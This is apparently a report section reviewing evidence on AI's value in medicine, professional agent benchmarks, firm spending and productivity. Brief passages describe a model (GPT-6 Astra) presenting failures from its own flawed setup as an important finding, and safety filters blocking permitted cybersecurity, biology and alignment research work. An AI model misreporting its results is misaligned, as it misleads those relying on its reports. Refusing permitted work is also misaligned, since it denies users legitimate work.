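Later studies leave little doubt that models can diagnose well from written information. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which runs OpenAI's GPT-5 as several agents that challenge each other's conclusions. The cases unfolded in steps, as they do in a hospital. The system could ask for more details and order tests, and it revised its diagnosis as results came in. Generalist doctors worked through the same kind of simulation. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes these results:

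| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The claim that the system is four times as accurate as doctors compares its 83% with the 22% that doctors scored on the hard cases without reference materials. When doctors could use textbooks and online references, as they can at work, the system was 2.3 times as accurate. On the emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, because the journal picks unusual cases for its readers to learn from. GPT-5 may also have read some of the journal's cases in training, since the journal has published them.

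The cases came from real patients, but the encounters were simulations, and the study did not measure anyone's health. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual doctors, not teams of specialists. A generalist would normally ask a specialist for help with one of the journal's cases. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system. As described, that study will compare the system's assessments with doctors' but will not measure how patients fare afterwards.

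According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel gave OpenAI's model o1 a series of tests, some of which used the records of real emergency patients. Overall, the model matched and often beat the doctors. In one case it correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the patient's symptoms. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's advice could not affect them. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients still under treatment.

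### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model tool called AI Consult during real appointments. The tool's first version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button during the visit and chose what the feedback should cover. The later version used in the study ran in the background, checked the patient's record as the clinician filled it in, and displayed a warning if it found a likely mistake. The clinician decided whether to act on the warning.

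The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed records from both groups. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This study is the best evidence that a language model can improve medical decisions, because clinicians were treating real patients in their normal jobs. It has two main weaknesses. First, the reviewers judged care from the written record, and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the apparent improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Second, OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran the study with Penda.

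Penda also asked patients afterwards how they were, and found no significant difference between the groups. The avoided errors may still have mattered. Most primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, so an improvement in the few who would not have recovered is hard to detect, even with tens of thousands of visits.

### Members of the public asking for advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) cites surveys finding that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. To test how well this works, the researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten invented scenarios each and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to name the conditions they were worried about and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers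 randomly assigned each person GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. Most people in the last group used a search engine or what they already knew.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for any mention of a relevant condition. This makes it possible to see where the right answer got lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
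|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Compared with people assigned a model, those without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that a little under half of them did so. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and all of them chose the best option less than half the time.

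The first loss occurred because people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of what the model needed. People at home don't know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would have asked about them. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

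The second loss occurred because people couldn't tell which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Fixing just one of these problems would not have been enough. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and people included it in their final answer in at most half of those. If people had given the models all the information but still used only half of the right suggestions, they would have named a relevant condition about 47% of the time, roughly the same as people without a model. This rough calculation ignores anyone who thought of the right condition unaided.

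Judging how urgently a symptom needs care is a different skill from naming a disease. Given the full scenario, the models recommended the best course of action only 56% of the time on average, so many people would have received poor advice about what to do even if they had used the models perfectly.

All three models are old, and a current one might recover much of the missing information by asking better questions. Neither high exam scores nor good results with simulated patients would be strong evidence of that. Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions had little relation to how well people did with the models. When the researchers replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

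### Why people get less from a model than it can do alone

Doctors and patients lose the benefit of a good model in different ways. Patients often lack the knowledge to describe a problem properly or recognise a good answer. Doctors can do both, but they may reject a correct suggestion because it conflicts with what they already think.

Suppose a doctor and a model both judge 100 cases. Both are right in 68 and both are wrong in three. Only the model is right in 22, and only the doctor is right in seven, so the doctor alone scores 75 and the model alone scores 90. If the doctor sees the model's suggestions but changes their mind in only two of the 22 cases, and otherwise keeps their own view, they score 77. To beat the model, the doctor would have to reject more wrong suggestions than right ones, which is hard because, in the cases where only one of them is right, 22 of the model's suggestions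 are right and seven are wrong.

Telling the doctor to trust the model more would raise the score in this example, up to 90 if the doctor always accepted its answer. But the doctor would also accept more wrong answers, and with a weaker model the score would fall. The consultants who followed GPT-4's advice and chose the wrong brand made that mistake, and one of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". People need a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and a model's tone doesn't provide it.

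The problem also occurs with other kinds of AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who used AI to read chest X-rays did no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

A model that works "alone" in these studies still depends on people, so the results don't show that hospitals should leave diagnosis to it. In the trials by Goh and colleagues, doctors had written the cases and decided which facts to include. In practice, somebody has to examine the patient and notice that the rash is purple. Goh and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't support diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

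Changing how the model's advice reaches the person may work better. AI Consult took its information from the record, so nobody had to describe the case, and it interrupted only when it found a likely mistake. This may be why clinicians gained more from it than doctors did from a separate chat window, but that is only a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways.

### Whether doctors lose skills

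A doctor who relies on AI for years might get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marked possible growths on the video and was not a language model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

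The fall is worrying because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Watching a video for small growths also takes constant visual attention, which may fade faster than the ability to reason about a disease.

There is much less evidence on how language models affect people's own skills. In the Argentine office trial by Cruces and colleagues, people who had used AI understood the problem just as well afterwards, but they had done only one short task. Trials such as the one with rheumatology students measure how well people diagnose with a model's help, and people could do well in them without learning to diagnose by themselves. If writing a note makes a doctor review the case and notice that something doesn't fit, a doctor who only approves a scribe's drafts might notice less.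 No trial in this report tested this, and the scribe trials were all too short to settle it.

### Which medical uses are clearly valuable

AI scribes probably meet the standard of clear value for making doctors' work less exhausting, since two randomised trials in different health systems found this benefit. They don't yet meet it for saving much time or treating more patients. The main doubt is about harm from errors in the record, so hospitals that buy scribes should regularly compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings.

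Help with diagnosis and treatment does not meet the standard yet, although the models' ability to provide it is no longer in serious doubt. Penda's results are promising enough to justify larger trials elsewhere, run by someone other than a model developer. Those trials would need to focus on patients who are sick enough for a mistake to matter, and count deaths, hospital admissions and delayed diagnoses.

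Chatbots that advise the public are further from meeting that standard, because the people in Bean and colleagues' trial would have been better off with a search engine. The result could be different with a current model, or for people without access to a doctor or a better source of information. A trial with current models would have to use real patients and check whether those who needed urgent care got it in time.

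## Can models deliver a whole piece of professional work

The trials in programming, office work, law and medicine each measured something different, so they can't show whether a model is better at contracts than at diagnoses. Other tests use the same measure for many occupations. Researchers give an agent a complete assignment, such as producing a floor plan or a financial model, and judge whether a client or employer would accept the result. The best models match experts on one of these tests but fail most of the assignments on others.

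### Who sets the work and who judges it

OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a written request and usually some files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison typically took over an hour. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 later reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

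The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork supplied 550 projects, and the researchers kept the 240 that were complete and of professional quality. These include 3D models, animations, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained reviewers vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

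When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise comes from a better setup. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150, work for 24 hours, use more than 30 professional applications and revise its work after criticism from a second agent. But Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% with a similar setup and a smaller budget that rarely ran out, so the model itself matters too.

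For *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), more than 250 experts contributed past projects that had taken them days or weeks. These became 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of work. Computer programs do most of the judging by comparing the agent's files with a reference that the agent can't see, and the agent passes a task only if it earns full marks.

In June 2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed none of the 38 hardest, while a few other agents passed one each and the rest passed none. Opus 5.5 has since scored 38.2% on a similar set of 147 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses a newer set of 122 tasks, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%. The 38.2% is the better measure of progress since June, because the newer set may be easier.

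Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models a month later, including these two, and that none met the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one small research organisation are weak evidence about other employers, but Epoch's staff know exactly what they need from each task, while an outside judge has to guess.

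### The same model at parity and at 2.5%

GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so different grading standards probably explain little of the gap. The setup may explain some of it, but the assignments differ a lot.

One difference is the type of file the client wants. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, whereas many freelance projects end in a video, audio recording or 3D model. In 2025, GPT-5 made formatting errors even in ordinary office files. More than half of the PDFs it made for GDPval contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to convert its files to images and look at them. This instruction and others about checking its work raised the share of comparisons it won by five percentage points.

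Freelance clients often want files that are much harder to get right. In the early tests, Scale Labs found work of amateur quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%. Newer models have the same problems in less obvious forms. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator, and its 3D model of the room was malformed.

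A quick look at the picture would not have revealed the problem, and AI reviewers miss such problems too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human reviewers about older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it accepted was not good enough. To judge a 3D model properly, a reviewer has to open it in the right program and inspect it from several sides, and agents are still bad at using such programs. A firm that buys this kind of work from an agent would need a skilled person to check it, which is less true of code with good tests.

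GDPval's requests also contain all the context an expert would need, while Epoch's tasks require the model to find more of it by itself. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

In another of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first, but the instructions didn't include this step.

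Agents' Last Exam suggests that a lack of professional knowledge holds agents back more than difficulty using a computer. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but passed only 23.3% of the 105 exam tasks that an agent can attempt from a command line. It passed about the same share of the whole exam, 24.0%, so unfamiliar graphical software can't be the main reason it failed. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used specialised software.

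The evidence is mixed on whether the length of the assignments is also to blame. The median freelance project took more than twice as long as the median task in GDPval's graded set, and models did best on GDPval tasks that take people under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, models were no less likely to succeed on longer projects. Transcribing a piece of music, for example, can be quick for a professional and still be beyond the models, which can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

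### Partial credit

Scores also depend on whether partly correct work earns credit. Suppose each assignment has 20 requirements, and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The same work would score 90% on average with partial credit, but only about 12% (0.9^20) if an assignment had to meet all 20 requirements to count.

If the chance for each requirement rises to 97%, the average score goes up by seven points, while the share of perfect assignments jumps from 12% to 54%. This may be one reason why pass rates can stay low for years and then climb quickly. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding can ruin half the requirements at once, so the gap between the two kinds of score is usually smaller than in this example. It is still large in Agents' Last Exam:

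| Agent and tasks | Passed outright | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, 67 easiest tasks | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, 55 tasks covering every field | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, 38 hardest tasks | 0% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 122 newer tasks | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The last row implies that Gemini 4 Carbon earned an average of about 58% on the tasks it failed. Whether such partly correct work is useful depends on what the agent left out or got wrong. A financial model that lacks one chart is nearly finished, but one with a wrong formula near the top may need rebuilding. The exam's scoring programs are meant to reflect this difference. For example, when the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, the program first checks whether the tool would collide with anything, and gives the agent zero if it would, however accurate the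 rest of the work is.

### Software and other fields

Models do somewhat better on software work in these tests, but the advantage is smaller and less consistent than software's reputation suggests. Epoch found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. In the June version of Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 earned the most partial credit in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, at roughly 55–85%. Business and legal tasks came next at 50–55%, and education was lowest, at under 25%. Sun and colleagues think these differences are partly due to developers training models far more on work close to coding. But the high score for agriculture shows that work close to coding isn't confined to software companies. The low score for education may rest on very few tasks, as the November version has only two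 for education and information together.

On the other tests, software is not the field where models do best. On GDPval, the best models of 2025 came close to experts in government, retail and wholesale trade. The first successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. GDPx, a test from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3% but is bad at software engineering.

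Comparing scores is mostly useful within a single test, because test makers choose how hard to make their tasks. Snorkel AI lists a best score of 46.0% on its own legal test and 16.6% on one that requires changes to several files of a program at once, but this doesn't show that models are better at law than at programming. Even within one test, a low score may not mean that a model lacks the ability. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 lost marks on GDPx because their safety filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research.

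### Too tidy and too strict

Critics say these tests overstate what models can do because they leave out the messy parts of a job. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversations between people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client. Agents' Last Exam excludes any task without a checkable answer, so an agent may have to reproduce an existing computer game but never design a good one. Leaving out work that a program can't mark probably raises the scores, since models tend to be weaker at such work.

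The Remote Labor Index gives a better reason to doubt that models have reached parity with experts, as GDPval found, than Epoch AI's related objection that AI's effects on the economy remained muted. GPT-5.2 completed only six of the index's 240 freelance projects, and it would have completed more if it could replace experts generally. Epoch AI's objection is weaker than it seems because, as OpenAI's researchers point out, electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. A model could be as good as an expert long before the effect appeared in economic statistics.

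There are also good reasons to think the tests are too strict. A freelancer can ask the client questions, send a draft and correct it, while the agents submit their work once and get no reply. The Remote Labor Index also sets a standard that an ordinary freelancer wouldn't always meet, because the researchers had already removed lower-quality projects. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail some of the time, so 15.8% shouldn't be compared with 100%.

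Pass-or-fail scoring also undercounts useful drafts. OpenAI asked experts to reassess the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They most often called it acceptable but not as good, and in 23% of ratings they thought the model's version was better. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, fewer than a fifth of all its deliverables were unfit for use. That is a far better record than its 39% win rate suggests, and many workers could have started from its drafts. However, the experts rated about 3% of the losing work as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is up to about one in 55 of all its deliverables, and somebody would have to read every deliverable to find the catastrophic ones.

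### What a pass is worth

The results are strong evidence that agents can now complete some substantial assignments without help, and that the share they can complete is growing quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how much money a client would save, because a client doesn't know in advance which assignments the agent will get right.

The formula for when a draft saves time also works with money. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, and the average project cost $633. If the successful projects were of average price, a client who tried it on everything and paid a freelancer to redo the failures would save about $100 per project in freelancers' fees. The client would come out ahead only if the agent and the checking cost less than that. Fable 5 was allowed to spend up to $150, though it often spent less, and an hour of a skilled reviewer's time could cost most of the $100. Trying the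 agent on every project would therefore probably lose money. A client who used it only for the kinds of work it usually gets right could do much better, but the overall score doesn't show which kinds those are.

The tests also can't show whether anyone needed the extra work, or whether people would use the model well. Models' better scores on coding tests did not lead developers to get noticeably more work merged, and doctors with GPT-4 did worse at diagnosis than GPT-4 alone.

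Epoch had planned to include a task on making basic charts, but removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their own work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the average score down, and the 65% leaves out the one piece of work that Epoch has begun to hand over to models.

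## What firms pay for and what returns they record

Spending and use offer some evidence, apart from trials, of where AI is most valuable, because firms can cancel tools that don't help and know their own work better than any test designer. Coding accounts for a large share of both, which suggests that AI is most valuable there. But the person who pays for AI is often not the person who uses it, and coding's share of use varies enormously from one set of records to another.

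### What a purchase proves

Someone who has spent their own money on a chatbot every month for two years probably finds it useful. An employer's purchase is weaker evidence of usefulness, because the people who approve it may never use the tool and the people who use it may have no choice. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, for example, the order came from leadership. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes firms that promote "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as possible. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Workers who feel watched have a reason to use AI whether or not it helps.

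Much of the spending also pays for experiments. *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, a survey by the investment firm Madrona, found that 83% of enterprises had put fewer than half of their AI pilots into regular use over the past 12 months, and more than a third had put fewer than a quarter into regular use. Yet nearly half now have a separate, new budget for AI. These figures show that firms drop tools, so continued payment after a pilot is better evidence of value than the first payment.

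Revenue from coding agents shows how much firms are willing to spend, which can be far above or below what they gain. A firm that pays $200 a month for a coding agent might gain $2,000. Suppliers can also sell below cost for as long as investors and lenders cover the difference. If an agent costs its supplier $500 a month to run, a firm that pays $200 for it may be getting good value while the two companies together lose money.

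Spending figures often don't show what the money is for, either. According to the investment firm a16z, 44% of the enterprises it surveyed use Anthropic's models in production, and OpenAI receives about 56% of spending. Those shares compare suppliers, but a bank that buys Claude could be using it for code, credit reports or both.

### Who uses AI, and for which tasks

The best evidence on use comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, for which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents named their occupation and saw the ten tasks that O\*NET rates as most important for it. They then picked the tasks they did and those for which they regularly used AI.

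Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a research summary, reports that 45% of workers used AI for their jobs by May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the workers who do them, and none by more than 70%. Similarly, LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) reports from Google's records that even in occupations that have adopted AI, people use it for a median of 21% of tasks.

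Computing jobs have some of the highest rates of AI use in the survey, at 85.4% for information security analysts. But the rate is also around 80% for public relations specialists, personal financial advisers and chief executives, about the same as for computer programmers. The most common uses include reading documents for technical information (61.3% of workers who do this task use AI for it) and preparing research reports (60.7%).

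How many workers use AI is a poor guide to how much it has been shown to help them. Customer support has some of the best evidence of benefit of any occupation, yet only 30.1% of customer service representatives said they used AI, though some may not think of the suggestions on their screen as AI. Among people who research laws and precedents, 50.1% use AI for that task, even though invented citations cause problems in legal research. The survey's respondents are spread over several hundred occupations, so the figure for any one is rough, but only a very large error could explain the mismatch between use and measured benefit.

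Low use doesn't prove low value. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, though a common measure of AI's technical potential would predict 61%. Privacy rules may explain much of that gap. Use also varies widely among people in the same job. Bick and colleagues found that the task explains about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it. Adding the person's general tendency to use AI raises that to 44%. Age, education and sex account for little of this. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more tasks, which suggests that many non-users haven't yet learned how.

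### Why chat logs disagree about coding

AI companies can also count what people ask their products to do. The results depend heavily on the company, as Bick and colleagues found when they put three sets of logs next to their survey:

| Share of AI uses | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
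| Editing written material | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Gathering information from sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

O\*NET lists programming separately from software design, so coding's full share is higher than the first row suggests. Software dominates the Claude data but makes up little of the Copilot data, partly because different people choose different products. The Copilot data come from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 200,000 conversations from 2024 with a free chatbot that Microsoft offered to the public. The Claude and ChatGPT data leave out accounts that employers pay for, a serious gap in evidence about what firms buy.

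Anthropic has separate data on firms that connect Claude to their own software. According to iAfrica, the ten most common tasks made up almost a third of this traffic in November 2025, and much of it involved writing and changing code. This is decent evidence that coding was the leading use among Anthropic's business customers, though the data cover only one supplier.

The software that sorts the logged conversations also misclassifies work, because it usually doesn't know the user's occupation. If a hospital manager asks Claude to build a tool for scheduling nurses, the log may record the task as software design, while the manager would describe it in a survey as running the hospital. Bick and colleagues think this is why so many conversations are classified under a few generic activities. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing, although only 2.4% of workers are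 in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing as a task.

Even perfect classification would leave a problem, because the number of conversations about a task is the product of three things:

conversations = amount of the task in the economy × share done with AI × conversations each time

Suppose people use AI equally often to fix bugs and to improve emails. If each bug takes 12 messages and each email takes two, the usage log will contain six times as many messages about bugs. A task can therefore make up most of the log because the AI needs a lot of correction.

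Coding outside software jobs also makes occupations harder to compare. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but used AI to build a program that monitors filtration. Any benefit from that program goes to the plant, so some of the value of AI coding will show up in fields other than software.

### Agents spread beyond programmers

Programmers adopted agents first, but others are catching up. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About 20% of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as developers were. OpenAI also reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through an organisation's account had grown 189-fold since August 2025, which is possible only because the starting number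 was very small.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study from OpenAI, found that software work was still the most common use in every group. They also compared how many people used Codex with how much of the text from Codex and ChatGPT it produced:

| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the text produced |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
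| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly everyone | 99.8% |

In organisations, about a sixth of users account for all of Codex's output, so a measure based on text mostly describes a few heavy users. The amount of text is also a bad measure of value. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median monthly output of AI text rose 13-fold among OpenAI employees in legal roles and more than 50-fold among its researchers. That doesn't mean OpenAI's lawyers got 13 times as much legal work done. An agent that fails five times and succeeds on the sixth attempt produces more text than one that succeeds at once. And because OpenAI doesn't ration their use, employees have little reason to skip requests that are barely worth making.

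The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model made these estimates from the requests, so the figures measure what people asked for, not whether Codex delivered it.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic now produces more code per person, closes more sales per salesperson and processes more contracts, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. The sales and contract results are some of the more interesting evidence that agents help outside coding. However, customers were also rushing to buy Claude, which would have raised sales per salesperson even without agents. The study also found that non-technical employees would need half the working week just to read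 everything their agents wrote.

### Returns that companies report

Company surveys differ on the returns from AI. Three in four leaders of large American companies reported positive returns in a 2025 survey by Knowledge at Wharton, and Anthropic's *2026 State of AI Agents Report* says 80% of organisations see measurable returns. But only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, and that share had not grown.

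These results can all be true. Suppose a company with an operating profit of $50 million spends $100,000 on AI and gets $150,000 back. It has earned a 50% return, but its profit has risen by only 0.1%, too little to notice in its accounts. It is harder to answer yes to McKinsey's question, so its figure is better evidence about whether AI has changed a company's finances, but it is weak evidence that the other 63% wasted their money.

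The results also depend on who was surveyed. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* presents a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, who probably approved the purchases they were judging. It reports that coding leads adoption, at nearly 90% of organisations. Technical leaders would know how their programming teams use AI, but might not know how the legal department uses it. None of these surveys compares a company's profits with what it would have earned without AI, so the returns executives report are guesses, even when they answer honestly.

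In the Census Bureau's broader sample, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The remaining businesses, about three quarters of the total, have no return to report. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 45% of workers use AI. The two surveys are consistent if large firms are more likely to adopt AI or if many workers use it without their employer's involvement.

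### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Interviews can show why a gain does or doesn't appear in a firm's accounts. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so they don't represent the economy, and as paying customers they presumably think better of AI than most firms do.

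Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly helped employees, according to Huxiu. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, though some may have had several reasons and found AI the easiest one to mention. Nine had cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development, customer service and law. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off.

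Some gains never reach the employer. One executive discovered that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. That company's records would understate the time AI saved on tasks, and a survey of its managers would miss the savings entirely.

Other companies lose part of the gain to extra work. Interviewees described a "Claude grenade", in which a heavy user sends the IT team about seven pages of AI-written instructions and the team has to work out what the sender wants. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after adding up the costs.

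### Productivity across industries and countries

National statistics are the broadest test of returns because they include everyone's mistakes and wasted subscriptions. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) presents calculations by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research. He grouped together information, professional services and finance, the three American industries generally considered the heaviest users of AI.

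| Growth in output per worker, per year | 2005 to 2022 | Since the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, professional services and finance | 2.2% | 5% |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The speed-up is largest in the information industry, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing. Its output rose 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while its jobs fell 10%, so output per job rose 50%. Output per job would have risen 35% if the industry had produced the same output without cutting jobs.

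AI coding tools may deserve some credit for this rise in productivity, but it began in 2022, long before agents were any good. Interest rates were rising, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A company that lays off people it didn't need raises its output per worker without any new technology. The Financial Times also found little sign of a productivity rise in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where people can buy the same models. If AI were the main cause, productivity would probably have risen at least slightly in those places too.

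Goldman Sachs economists found weaker employment growth in the service industries that rely more on AI, but other changes in those industries could also explain the correlation. The industries most exposed to AI had about 10,000 fewer jobs than their long-run trend over three months, which is very small for an economy as large as America's.

Productivity across the US economy has not risen sharply. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That increase could easily include a modest gain from AI, because growth varies from year to year by more than such a gain would add.

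### From a cheaper task to a richer economy

A simple calculation shows why even a large gain in one field barely moves national figures:

gain for the economy ≈ the tasks' share of national income × the cost saving

If some tasks account for 2% of national income and AI makes them 30% cheaper, the economy gains 0.6%. The same work now takes 1.4% of income instead of 2%, which frees 0.6% for other uses. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It implies that even if AI made those tasks free, the economy would gain only about 2%.

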